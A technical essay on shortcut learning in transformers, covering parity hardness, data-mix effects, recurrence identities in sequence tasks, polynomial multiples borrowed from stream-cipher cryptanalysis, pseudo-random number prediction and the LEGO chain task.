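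Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, Ma and colleagues repeated Abbe's tasks with five runs per setting, and the standard transformer still failed on the hidden strings. On the circular target, it scored 94% on strings from the training region and 4% on hidden ones. On the majority vote of three, the transformer averaged 60% on hidden strings, while the lowest-degree rule gets the sign right on half of them.

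Their trainable attention mask, initially set to favour the interactions that the task needs, raised accuracy on hidden strings to 99% for the circular target and 100% for the majority vote. A mask with random starting values didn't help on two-bit parity. Setting the starting values of the ordinary attention weights to favour the needed interactions didn't help either, because training erased that bias. The preference for low degree therefore depends on the architecture, but removing it this way requires the designer to know already which bits matter.

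The improvement is also smaller on the first target in the table above, where the outputs are not just signs. The mean squared error on hidden strings fell from 15.0 to 5.4. Following the lowest-degree rule exactly would give 19.25, because that rule's output has the right size but the wrong sign on every hidden string. Always answering 0 would give 4.8, so even the modified transformer had not learned the target on those strings.

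### Why parity takes so long to learn

Because each step of gradient descent has to lower the error, a rule is easy to learn if its unfinished versions are already useful. When bits are random and independent, each correct term that a network adds to a polynomial lowers the mean squared error by the square of that term's coefficient. Compare the majority vote and the parity of three bits:

| Terms in place | Error for majority | Error for parity |
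|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one single-bit term | 3/4 | 1 |
| two single-bit terms | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three single-bit terms | 1/4 | 1 |
| the product of all three bits | 0 | 0 |

The parity column is based on the assumption that the single-bit terms keep their correct coefficient, which is zero. The network gets no reward until it combines all three bits.

Omitting some strings from the training data can make a single bit predictive. If two-bit parity data lacks $(-1,-1)$ and the other three strings are equally common, the answer is always $-1$ when $x_0 = -1$, but can be either value when $x_0 = 1$. This gives gradient descent a signal that the full data doesn't provide, so it can start building the linear rule immediately.

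With complete data, the slow part is finding the right bits. Suppose the answer is the parity of $K$ bits out of $d = 50$, and the network has to discover which ones. There are 1,225 possible pairs, 19,600 triples, 230,300 sets of four and 2,118,760 sets of five. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 30 examples are almost always enough to identify the right set of five. If the labels contain no errors, solving linear equations modulo 2 quickly finds a matching parity. Gradient descent instead works with averages over examples. On random bits, the averages for any two different parities are uncorrelated, so ruling out one candidate reveals almost nothing about the others.

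Computer scientists study this limitation through *statistical queries*, in which a learner can only ask for approximate averages over the data. The known lower bound for such learners grows like $d$ to a power proportional to $K$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that several kinds of network learn small cases in about $d^{O(K)}$ steps, which is close to that bound. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reaches the bound with a form of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient component. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that if $K$ can be anything up to $d$, gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in $d$.

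These bounds describe the search and do not mean that training reaches a dead end. For one tree-shaped network, *Benign Loss Landscapes* shows that a downhill path exists even after the network has half learned parity, though progress from there may still be very difficult. Training can also make progress while the error curve is flat. Barak and colleagues show that the averaged gradient contains a faint signal from the relevant bits, which training slowly amplifies. The error hardly changes until the signal is strong enough, and then drops suddenly. Someone who stops a run because the curve is flat may conclude that the network can't learn the task when it was partway there.

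Breaking parity into smaller pieces avoids most of the search. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn a $K$-bit parity as a chain of two-bit parities. It learns them all at once when trained with rewards, and one after another when trained on worked examples. Abbe and colleagues instead split up the task by ordering the data. They first trained a plain network on strings with at most one $-1$, then at most two, and so on up to 30. At each stage the network could learn a low-degree substitute whose terms helped it find the next ones. The network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, but failed to learn it from up to 100,000 examples in the usual order. A preference for shortcuts can therefore help training if the data keeps making the current shortcut wrong.

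A shortcut that remains available may have the opposite effect. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers perform very well on noisy parity data, which it attributes to a strong bias toward simple rules. But on some complex targets with shortcuts, they often fail even to fit the training data. The cause is uncertain, but one hypothesis is that attention finds the relevant bits quickly only when the gradient's signal is strong compared with its noise.

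### How the mix of examples changes the outcome

How fast a network learns a pattern also depends on how common the pattern is. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split a network's output into patterns that the network learns independently. In the simplified setting where these patterns stay fixed, the remaining error in pattern $i$ after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. For linear networks and clustered data, they show that larger clusters produce larger $\lambda_i$. If 95% of the examples share a convenient feature, the network therefore learns that feature first. Their experiments use images, but two studies of sequence tasks show more precisely how the mix of examples affects learning.

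#### Varying the distances

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a copying task. Each sequence contains $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, the answer, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and then the trigger again. The network must output the token that followed the first trigger.

One rule is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. Researchers call the attention mechanism that does this an *induction head*. But in training, both stretches of irrelevant tokens have length $\ell$, so the second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at position $\ell + 2 = (T+1)/2$. A network can therefore also get every training sequence right by copying the token at the halfway point. This positional shortcut fails when the two stretches differ in length, which happens only in the test.

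Kawata and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the *max-sum ratio*. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of the distance $\ell$ in training,

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

With a single distance, $R = 1$. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, $R$ is about 0.27.

The ratio $R$ comes from how attention stores the two rules. For the shortcut, a network needs a separate link between positions for each distance, such as 9 to 5, 11 to 6 and 13 to 7. Each link gets stronger only when its own distance occurs, roughly in proportion to $q_\ell/\ell$. The copying link, from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence, is the same at every distance, so all the examples strengthen it. $R$ is the strength of the strongest positional link divided by the combined strength of the copying link. If there are several trigger tokens, each needs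 its own copying link, and the examples are divided among them.

For $N$ triggers, Kawata and colleagues proved that the network generalises to unequal distances if $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N$, and fails on some test sequences if $R$ is above another threshold of the same order. The proof covers a greatly simplified model, a one-layer transformer trained with one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices, whose input already includes the identity of the preceding token. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, with better accuracy on unequal distances as the range of training distances widened, but the change was less sharp than in the simplified model.

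Adding more distances can be inefficient. Suppose there are four triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/4. If all distances are equally likely, a range that starts at 1 has to go up to 31, but one that starts at 4 needs only the seven distances from 4 to 10. Computation per sequence is lowest when the probability of each distance is proportional to its length, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for distances 1 to 4 and makes all four positional links equally weak.

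In this task, greater variety means the shortcut takes more capacity to store, but never makes it wrong. In other tasks, variety works by producing examples that contradict the shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to add two random numbers, long chains of carried digits were rare, so looking at a few neighbouring digits was nearly always enough. With position labels on the digits, the transformers could add longer numbers than in training, but they failed when the carry chains were longer too. Training them on examples with uniformly drawn carry-chain lengths made them succeed on those longer chains.

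#### Favouring the shortcut

*When Data Imbalance Helps* finds that a network can learn the target more easily when more examples agree with the shortcut. The task is again the parity of the sum of five integers, but in the main version the shortcut is the parity of the largest integer instead of the first. The experimenters trained on 16,384 sequences at each level of agreement and ran each setting 30 times. A run counted as a success if the network ever got all 2,048 test sequences right, where the test included only sequences on which the shortcut is wrong. The table gives the number of successes. A *head* is one of the attention computations that run side by side in a layer.

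| Network | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The proposed explanation is *shortcut saturation*. At 90% agreement, a network soon fits nearly all the examples that match the shortcut, and these stop contributing much to the gradient. The other 10% still produce large errors and come to dominate training. In the two-layer, two-head networks, their gradient ended up about 17 times the majority's. At 50% agreement, the shortcut is useless, so saturation can't occur, and the network has to learn a hard parity problem with no reward for partial solutions.

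Saturation can't be the full explanation. In one-layer networks with one head, the gradient from the minority was also about nine times as large, yet none of the 30 runs succeeded. The paper suggests that a second layer gives the network room to build the target rule while keeping the shortcut, but this is an interpretation of measurements made during training. In one task with remainders modulo 3, a one-layer network did better than all the two-layer ones.

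The successes did not always last either. With stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached a perfect score at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance. Counting a run as a success if it was ever perfect overstates the method's reliability.

The result also depends on the examples that contradict the shortcut. If the shortcut fit every training example, a network that had learned it would have no errors left to correct. A designer who can't produce contradicting examples could still vary the training data so that the shortcut takes more capacity to store, as in the copying task.

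## Identities between neighbouring positions

A shopkeeper can update a seven-day sales total each evening by adding today's sales to yesterday's total and subtracting the sales from seven days ago, instead of adding all seven numbers again. This works because neighbouring totals share six of their seven terms, so the difference between them has only two terms. A network can use the same shortcut in many sequence tasks if it can read the previous answer. In a task with *feedback* it always can, because each answer goes back into the sequence as an input for later ones.

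### A sum that takes two tokens

Dong ran into such a shortcut while measuring how training time grows with part count. The sequences have 64 tokens, each a number from 0 to 63. By default the generator draws a token at random, with odds that depend on the token before it. With some fixed probability it instead makes the position *enabled* and writes there the sum of the previous $K$ tokens:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + s_{t-2} + \dots + s_{t-K} \pmod{64}.$$

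Now suppose that the position just before is enabled too, so that $s_{t-1} = s_{t-2} + \dots + s_{t-K-1}$. Subtracting this equation from the one above cancels the $K-1$ terms that they share and leaves $s_t - s_{t-1} = s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1}$, or

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1} \pmod{64}.$$

When each term is the sum of the previous $K$ terms, doubling the latest term and subtracting the term $K$ positions before it gives the next one, so $x_{n+1} = 2x_n - x_{n-K}$. The latest term counts twice because it is both the previous total and the newest entry in the sum. The rule uses two tokens for any $K$. For $K = 3$, it has the same form as the shortcut in Chen and colleagues' sums modulo 127.

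Take $K = 3$ and start with 5, 11, 20:

| Position | Sum of the last three | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 + 11 + 20 = 36 | needs a token before the start |
| 5 | 11 + 20 + 36 = 67, which leaves 3 | 2·36 − 5 = 67, which leaves 3 |
| 6 | 20 + 36 + 3 = 59 | 2·3 − 11 = −5, which leaves 59 |

If position 4 is not enabled and holds an unrelated 7 instead of 36, the target at position 5 is 11 + 20 + 7 = 38, but the shortcut gives 2·7 − 5 = 9. The error is 9 − 38 = −29, which equals 7 − 36. In general, the shortcut's error is the preceding token minus the sum it would hold if its position were enabled.

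The shortcut is correct again as soon as a token follows the rule. If 38 appears at position 5, the target at position 6 is 20 + 7 + 38 = 65, or 1 modulo 64, and the shortcut also gives 2·38 − 11 = 65. The disagreement set therefore consists of the positions right after a token that breaks the rule. A random token matches its sum by chance about once in 64 times if all values are equally likely.

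So how well the shortcut fits the data depends on how often positions are enabled. If every position is enabled, as in Chen and colleagues' task, no training example contradicts the shortcut. If the generator enables each position independently with probability 0.9, the shortcut is wrong for about one enabled position in ten, and at 0.5 it is wrong for about half. Dong does not state the probability for the runs described below, so it is hard to judge how often the training data contradicted the shortcut.

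At $K = 2$ the shortcut reads two tokens, the same number as the target rule, but one of them is further back than any the target rule reads. The shortcut reads one fewer token than the target rule at $K = 3$ and four fewer at $K = 6$.

### Which rule the networks learned

Dong trained two-layer transformers, with vectors of 256 numbers at each position, on batches of 64 sequences. The *formation time* is the number of training steps until next-token accuracy first reaches 50% on 256 test sequences. Every position in the test sequences was enabled, which makes both rules right almost everywhere, so a network could reach 50% accuracy with either one.

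Dong expected each extra token in the sum to multiply the formation time by a constant factor, because a network gains nothing until it combines all the right tokens. But networks took 1,725 steps at $K = 3$ and only 1,138 at $K = 4$. Dong first explained this by an intermediate stage in which the networks added only some of the tokens, and checked by tracking accuracy on every partial sum during training. None of the eight runs lingered at a partial sum, and accuracy on partial sums never exceeded 0.03, against a chance level of 0.016.

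After that failure, Dong found the identity and built a discriminating probe for it. The probe compares accuracy at "broken" positions, where the preceding token is not enabled, with accuracy at "valid" ones, where both rules work. The ratio should be near 1 for a network that adds all $K$ tokens and near 0 for one that uses the shortcut. With eight runs for each $K$, the results were:

| $K$ | Formation time (steps) | Broken-to-valid accuracy ratio |
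|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1,738 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 938 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 962 | 0.03 |

The networks learned the sum at $K = 2$ and the shortcut from $K = 3$ upwards. The shortcut first has a lower part count than the sum at $K = 3$, and formation times stop increasing from there. This is good evidence that part count matters in this task, since nothing about the generator changes abruptly between $K = 2$ and $K = 3$.

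The ratios do not show what longer training would do. Accuracy at broken positions was 0.060 for $K = 3$ and 0.015 for $K = 4$, and dividing by the ratios puts accuracy at valid positions near one half for both. One half is also the threshold for formation, so Dong probably probed the networks around the time they crossed it. The networks may have learned the shortcut before the sum, and continued errors at broken positions would still push them towards the sum.

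Dong's account also predicts equal times from $K = 3$ on, because the shortcut always reads two tokens, but the time falls by almost half between $K = 3$ and $K = 5$. Dong doesn't explain why. Perhaps the two rules still compete at $K = 3$, where accuracy at broken positions is nearly four times chance.

### What Dong withdrew

Before finding the shortcut, Dong compared $K = 2$ with $K = 3$ to estimate how much one more part lengthens the formation time. The two times differ by a factor of 5.8, whose natural logarithm is about 1.75. But the networks learned the sum at $K = 2$ and the shortcut at $K = 3$, so the factor is a ratio of times for two different rules. Dong withdrew the estimate and relies instead on a parity task without feedback, in which one more bit multiplies the time by at least 11.

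The withdrawal is incomplete. The value 1.75 still appears in the preprint's theoretical argument and in a figure caption, and the factor of 5.8 reappears in a later discussion. Dong also uses this factor to calculate that if times had kept climbing, $K = 6$ would have taken about 300,000 steps (roughly 300 multiplied by 5.8 four times), some 350 times longer than it did. The table shows the levelling-off without this calculation.

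Dong kept two other findings from the networks labelled $K = 3$, but no longer attaches a part count to them. In the hardest settings, each with 60 runs, the wait for a rule to form was close to memoryless after an initial delay, so a network that had already trained for a long time without success was no nearer to succeeding. Doubling the number of attention heads cut the wait by a factor of about 2.4 in the regime where luck dominates. Both findings can hold for the shortcut as well as for the sum. A third result keeps its label because it uses only $K = 2$. Shrinking the vectors from 256 numbers to 96 and then to 64 raised the formation time from 300 steps to 900 and then 2,000.

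All of these measurements come from one preprint by an independent researcher and concern small networks, so I would not rely on the exact times. Anyone can check the algebra by hand, though.

### Shortcuts as multiples of a polynomial

Subtracting neighbouring equations is only one way to combine them, and polynomials give a convenient way to keep track of the others. Let $x^j$ stand for the token $j$ places after some starting position. The rule for $K = 3$ then becomes

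$$P(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x - 1,$$

which describes a combination of four consecutive tokens that always equals zero. Multiplying $P$ by $x$ moves the equation one place along the sequence, multiplying it by a number scales the equation, and adding polynomials adds equations. Every multiple of $P$ therefore describes another recurrence that the sequence satisfies.

Subtracting neighbouring equations amounts to multiplying by $x - 1$:

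$$(x-1)(x^K - x^{K-1} - \dots - x - 1) = x^{K+1} - 2x^K + 1.$$

The product has three terms however large $K$ is. If the leading coefficient is 1, a multiple with $w$ terms gives a rule that uses $w-1$ earlier tokens, so multiples with few terms give shortcuts that use few tokens.

Every linear recurrence that holds for all starting sequences is a multiple of $P$. Let $Q$ be such a recurrence, and divide it by $P$. The remainder has degree below $K$, so it describes a combination of $K$ consecutive tokens that is always zero. The first $K$ tokens can be anything, so we can set each one in turn to 1 and the others to 0, which shows that every coefficient of the remainder is zero. So $Q$ is a multiple of $P$. The argument works for any modulus because the leading coefficient of $P$ is 1, which makes division by $P$ always possible.

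A single sequence may satisfy additional recurrences. Over a finite field, where every nonzero number has an inverse, a periodic sequence has one *minimal polynomial*, and the recurrences it satisfies are exactly the multiples of that polynomial (*Period sets of linear recurrences over finite fields and related commutative rings*, 2018). *On the Characteristic Polynomial of Linearized Polynomials* (2025) states a similar result for number systems in which two nonzero numbers never multiply to zero. Arithmetic modulo 64 is not such a system, since $2 \cdot 32 = 0$. With $K = 3$, for example, the start 0, 32, 32 produces 0, 32, 32, 0, 0, 32, 32, 0, ..., which repeats every four tokens, unlike the sequences from most starts. Such starts are rare enough to ignore in training data but would be a poor choice for a test.

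The multiplier also determines how easily interruptions break a shortcut. Multiplying by $x - 1$ combines two equations, so two neighbouring positions must both be enabled. A multiplier with ten terms would need ten enabled positions, and if each is enabled with probability 0.9, all ten are enabled only about 35% of the time.

Some rules have even shorter multiples than the sum does. Consider $s_t = s_{t-1} - s_{t-2} + s_{t-3}$, which looks as if it should need three tokens. Multiplying its polynomial by $x + 1$ gives

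$$(x+1)(x^3 - x^2 + x - 1) = x^4 - 1,$$

so every token equals the one four places back. From 5, 11, 20, the rule gives 14 and then 5, 11, 20, 14 again, for as long as anyone cares to continue.

The sum has the same weakness modulo 2. The middle term of $x^{K+1} - 2x^K + 1$ disappears, and what remains is

$$s_t = s_{t-K-1} \pmod 2.$$

When each new bit in a sequence is the parity of the $K$ bits before it, any $K+1$ consecutive bits have an even sum. For example, with $K = 3$, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 0 continues 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Moving the window of $K+1$ bits along by one place drops one bit and adds another, and the two must be equal for the sum to stay even. A network asked for the parity of the last 100 bits can therefore copy the bit 101 places back. Parity is usually hard for transformers, but feeding each output back into the sequence reduces it to copying, which is one of the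 easiest tasks for them.

This may have happened in one of Dong's earlier designs. The preprint mentions a fully driven task with several parts that collapsed into copying a single token, but it doesn't give the modulus or the rule. The modulo-2 identity fits that description, but this explanation is a reconstruction, and other designs could fail in a similar way.

### An older search for the same thing

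Cryptographers have looked for polynomial multiples with few terms since long before transformers existed. A *stream cipher* encrypts a message by adding a sequence of random-looking bits to it. Many such ciphers produce these bits using *linear feedback shift registers*, devices in which each new bit is the sum modulo 2 of certain earlier bits. A register's output follows a linear recurrence with feedback, much like the summed task.

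In a *correlation attack*, the attacker treats the cipher's output as a noisy copy of one register's output. Peterlongo, Sala and Tinnirello (2014) trace this attack to Thomas Siegenthaler in *A Discrete Logarithm-based Approach to Compute Low-Weight Multiples of Binary Polynomials*. The recurrence serves as an error check because certain bits of the register's output must add up to zero. Each extra bit adds noise to the check. If each observed bit is right 75% of the time, a check on four bits comes out correctly 53.1% of the time, a bias that a few thousand checks can reveal. For a check on 31 bits, the excess over 50% is about two parts in ten billion, so the attacker wants multiples with as few terms as possible.

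Didier and Laigle-Chapuy, in *Finding low-weight polynomial multiples using discrete logarithm*, estimate how many there are. For a binary polynomial of degree $n$, the expected number of multiples with $w$ terms and degree at most $D$ is roughly

$$\frac{D^{\,w-1}}{(w-1)!\;2^n}.$$

The test polynomial has degree 53 and 31 terms, so its recurrence uses 30 earlier bits. For $w = 4$ and $D = 2^{20}$, the formula gives about 21 multiples, each of which yields a recurrence that uses only three earlier bits. Finding all of them took 47 seconds on a Pentium 4. However, those three bits may lie up to a million places back. An attacker with a long recording can still use such a recurrence, but a network that sees 64 tokens can't.

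The same kind of count suggests how unusual the plain sum is. For an arbitrary recurrence modulo a prime near 64, such as 61, one would expect a three-token rule to have a two-token replacement within about 12 places. For a six-token rule, one would expect to search more than 5,000 places back. The sum of six tokens, however, has a two-token replacement that reaches back only seven places. A sum is an obvious choice for a task designer because it's simple, but its equal coefficients also make the cancellation very effective.

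Cipher designers use such counts to pick polynomials that resist correlation attacks. For this purpose, Takshak and Sharma (2025), in *The Exact Enumeration of 4-nomial and 5-nomial Multiples*, give the exact number of multiples with four and five terms for the products of polynomials that arise when a cipher combines several registers. A cipher can be vulnerable even without a direct correlation. Peterlongo and colleagues describe how the output of the cipher E0 is not correlated with any single register, yet Lu and Vaudenay found an attack that recovers its internal state.

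To find identities that hold for every modulus, like $x^{K+1} - 2x^K + 1$, one can search among polynomials with integer coefficients. *Computing sparse multiples of polynomials* (2010) gives an algorithm for this that works under mild conditions on the polynomial's factors. For a fixed number of terms, the running time grows polynomially with the degree, but it rises steeply with the number of terms. This matters little to a task designer, who is mostly interested in two or three terms.

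### Sequences that repeat

A sequence that repeats after $p$ tokens satisfies $s_t = s_{t-p}$, which corresponds to the two-term polynomial $x^p - 1$. Each token can be copied from one period back without any arithmetic, as long as the period is short enough to fit into the training sequences.

For the summed task, the answer follows from the shortcut itself. When every position is enabled, moving $K+1$ places along the sequence has the effect

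$$x^{K+1} = 2x^K - 1 = 1 + 2(x^K - 1),$$

which is 1 modulo 2, so the lowest binary digit of every token repeats after $K+1$ places. Squaring an expression of the form $1 + 2u$ gives $1 + 4(u + u^2)$, so moving twice as far preserves the two lowest digits. Each further squaring doubles the distance and secures at least one more digit. Five squarings cover all six digits of a number below 64, and the whole sequence repeats after at most $32(K+1)$ tokens.

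Whole tokens repeat only after 96 positions for $K = 2$ and 128 for $K = 3$, too long for sequences of 64. The lower digits repeat much sooner. The example that began 5, 11, 20 continues with 36, 3, 59, 34, 32 and 61, so its parity repeats every four tokens: odd, odd, even, even. For $K = 3$, the two lowest digits repeat after eight positions, the three lowest after 16 and the four lowest after 32. A network can therefore copy part of each answer even when it can't copy the whole token.

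A sequence can repeat even when its rule is not linear. If a fixed table with 64 entries determines each token from the one before, some value must occur twice within the first 65 tokens, and from then on the sequence repeats the same cycle. For example, if the table sends 12 to 40, 40 to 7, 7 to 31 and 31 back to 40, a sequence starting at 12 runs 12, 40, 7, 31, 40, 7, 31 and continues to repeat 40, 7, 31. A network can predict everything after the second 40 by copying the token three places back, without having learned any of the table's entries.

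The cycles in a random table are short. Until a value repeats, each step is like drawing one of 64 numbers at random, as in the birthday problem. On average, the sequence visits 9.7 different values before one repeats. The repeated value is equally likely to be any of them, so the average cycle is about half as long, or roughly five tokens. *Random Mapping Statistics* (Flajolet and Odlyzko, 1990) analyses about twenty such quantities for random tables. *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* (Finch, 2022) gives the mean length of the longest cycle as $0.7824\sqrt{n}$ for large tables with $n$ entries, which comes to only 6.3 for 64.

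In a sequence of 64 tokens, copying predicts about 85% of the tokens after the first. A designer who sees a network score 85% might conclude that it has learned most of the table.

Dong mentions a table task that networks solved through periodic orbits, again without further detail. The calculation above reconstructs how that could happen, assuming that each token depends only on its predecessor. If the table used the last two tokens instead, it would have 4,096 entries and the average cycle would be about 40 tokens long. Most sequences of 64 tokens would end before repeating. A reversible table, in which no two values lead to the same next value, also has longer cycles. In a random reversible table of 64 values, a sequence takes 32.5 steps on average to return to its starting point.

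### Predicting pseudo-random numbers

Programmers who want long cycles can choose the rule accordingly. A *linear congruential generator* produces numbers that look random by repeating the step

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

If $m$ is a power of two (and at least 4), the sequence runs through all $m$ values before repeating exactly when $c$ is odd and $a - 1$ is divisible by 4. Even then, the $k$ lowest binary digits repeat earlier, every $2^k$ steps. Taking remainders modulo $2^k$ on both sides of the recurrence shows that these digits follow a generator with the same $a$ and $c$ but the smaller modulus $2^k$.

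With $m = 16$, $a = 5$ and $c = 3$, the sequence from 0 is 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. No number occurs twice, but modulo 4 the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 1 four times over, and every number in the second half differs by 8 from the number eight places earlier.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue such sequences and tested them on values of $a$ and $c$ absent from the training data. The network therefore had to work out the continuation from the sequence itself. A transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough for $m = 2048$.

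As the network reads more of the sequence, its accuracy jumps at each position that is a power of two. At position $t$, attention is strongest towards the token $2^k$ places back, where $2^k$ is the largest power of two that fits within the sequence so far. That token has the same $k$ lowest digits as the one the network must predict. When Tao and colleagues blocked attention to everything except the most attended position, the network could still copy those digits but could no longer predict the higher ones. It needs the weaker attention to other positions, which also lie at regular distances, to predict the higher digits.

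The network uses an identity between positions as part of a procedure that generalises. Jumping back $2^k$ places determines the low digits and shortens the periods of the remaining ones, which makes them easier to predict. I find it hard to call this a shortcut in the sense of a wrong rule, because the copied digits are correct for every full-period sequence, including those with new values of $a$ and $c$.

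The approach extends to moduli with other prime factors. Tao and colleagues also trained transformers on many moduli and tested them on new ones, which required at least three layers. Some attention heads sorted numbers by their remainders modulo small primes. For the modulus $2352 = 2^4 \cdot 3 \cdot 7^2$, disabling the head associated with 7 left the network unable to predict the base-7 digits, while its accuracy on the base-2 and base-3 digits fell but stayed above chance.

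Copying becomes a harmful shortcut when every training sequence has a short period. In the experiments with varying moduli, only some training sequences had periods short enough to repeat within the network's context (the stretch of tokens it can read). The transformers learned these early, by copying, and only later learned to predict the long-period sequences. Their accuracy on new moduli rose along with their accuracy on the long-period sequences. Tao and colleagues then trained a six-layer transformer on each kind separately. It never generalised when trained only on short-period sequences, while training only on long-period sequences let it generalise without the long delay after fitting the training data.

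This demonstration is cleaner than Dong's in one respect, because the experimenters removed the shortcut from the data and saw the outcome change. It also suggests that mixing in examples a network can solve by copying may slow its learning of the rule without preventing it.

*Permuted congruential generators* are designed to hide the weak low digits. They update a hidden state with the linear rule but output a scrambled version of it. The scrambling combines high digits with low ones, discards part of the result and, in some variants, rotates the rest by an amount that depends on the highest digits of the state. Every digit of the output then has the full period $m$.

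In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), transformers learned to predict these generators too. Four-layer networks, each trained on a single type of generator with a 16-bit state, reached nearly perfect accuracy after 128 outputs. A network trained on several types at once passed 90% after 512 outputs. Accuracy still jumps at powers of two, so some regularity in the digits must survive the scrambling, but Tao and Barkeshli did not identify it.

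They also tested plain linear generators that output only the highest bits of the state. With a 16-bit state and a single output bit, the network predicted the 256th output correctly 95% of the time. Copying from one period back can't explain this, because the highest bit repeats only after 65,536 steps.

Scrambling increases the number of outputs a network needs before it can predict the next one reliably. That number grows roughly as $m^{1/4}$ for plain linear generators, and as $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ for the scrambled type that Tao and Barkeshli studied most closely. For $m = 2^{22}$, the largest modulus they tried, a network needs 1,024 outputs of the scrambled type. From $m = 2^{20}$ upwards, training failed within the available budget unless it started from a network trained on a smaller modulus and mixed in some of that network's data. NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, uses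 a generator of this type with a 128-bit state by default. If the square-root scaling held at that size, a network would need $2^{63}$ outputs, or about nine billion billion.

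## Operations whose order does not matter

The shortcuts for recurrences reuse an earlier answer. In other tasks, a network can skip the intermediate answers because the operations *commute*, meaning that their order does not matter. For example, adding 3 and subtracting 7 commute, so starting from 5 gives 1 in either order. Doubling and adding 3 do not commute, since 5 becomes 13 if the doubling comes first and 16 if it comes second.

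When all the operations in a chain commute, the result depends only on which ones occur and how often. For example, there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ chains of 12 steps in which each step keeps or flips a sign, but only the number of flips matters, which is between 0 and 12. One attention layer can find this number by averaging over the whole string, without tracking the order of the steps.

### Counting minus signs

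Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, gave networks lists of clauses, each of which sets one variable equal to plus or minus another. The clauses form a single chain that starts from the number 1, but they appear in random order, and the network must give the value of every variable. (LEGO is short for "Learning Equality and Group Operations".) One of their examples has six clauses:

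$$a=+1;\quad b=-a;\quad e=+b;\quad d=-f;\quad c=+d;\quad f=+e.$$

The target rule follows the chain. It starts with $a = 1$, and then $b = -a = -1$, $e = b = -1$, $f = e = -1$, $d = -f = 1$ and $c = d = 1$. The clause for $f$ stands at the end of the list even though $d$ depends on it, so a reader has to jump around. (Zhang and colleagues print other values for $c$, $e$ and $f$, but those contradict the clauses.)

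The last variable in the chain can be found much faster. It is the only variable that appears once, because every other variable appears in the clause that defines it and again in the next clause, which uses it. Its value is the product of all the signs, which is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. In the example, $c$ appears once and there are two minus signs, so $c = 1$.

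This trick doesn't work for the variables in the middle. The value of $e$ depends only on the signs before it, and the network has to follow the chain to find them. However, a network that has the value of the last variable can also work backwards, because $c = +d$ gives $d$ from $c$ as easily as $c$ from $d$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some networks fill in the chain from both ends, which would roughly halve the number of sequential steps.

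Counting minus signs always gives the correct value for the last variable of a single chain. This requires checking every sign, but not working out the order of the clauses. The method fails on lists that the generator never produces. For example, the chain branches in $a=+1;\ b=-a;\ c=-a$. Both $b$ and $c$ are −1 and appear only once, but the two minus signs give an answer of 1. Counting also fails if a list repeats a clause or contains two separate chains.

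#### What the networks learned first

Zhang and colleagues trained two 12-layer encoders, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of 12 variables, numbered 0 to 11 in chain order. BERT has separate parameters for each layer, while ALBERT shares one set across all layers and so repeats the same computation 12 times.

When all 12 variables were training targets and the networks started from random parameters, accuracy on variable 11 rose earlier than on almost all the others, although a network that followed the chain would learn it last. Around the same time, accuracy fell on a variable the network had already learned, variable 3 in BERT and variable 2 in ALBERT. Accuracy on variable 11 later dropped too, then recovered along with the rest until both networks could predict the whole chain, so the shortcut was temporary in this setting.

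The network probably learns the parity of 12 signs so early because it doesn't have to search for the relevant ones, since every sign matters for the last variable. For a variable in the middle, the relevant signs are in different places in every list.

To test whether the shortcut does harm, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with only variables 0 to 4 and variable 11 as targets, then tested them on all 12 variables. Control networks trained on variables 0 to 4 alone. The networks that also trained on variable 11 had strictly more information, yet they did worse than the controls just beyond the 0 to 4 range, on variable 5 for BERT and variable 6 for ALBERT.

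Neither network generalizes far beyond its training range, even without the shortcut. With variables 0 to 5 as targets, BERT did only somewhat better than guessing on variable 6, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on variables 6 and 7 and had some success on variable 8. The experiment therefore shows the shortcut's harm only within a few variables of the training range, and accuracy varied considerably between runs.

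#### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which leave the data unchanged and make the target rule easier to learn. The first is to start from a BERT or ALBERT model pretrained on ordinary text. Some of BERT's attention heads link each token to its other occurrences, and others attend to neighbouring tokens. The LEGO task requires both patterns, the former to carry a value from clause to clause and the latter to carry it across the equals sign. In networks that started this way, variable 11 improved no earlier than the other variables.

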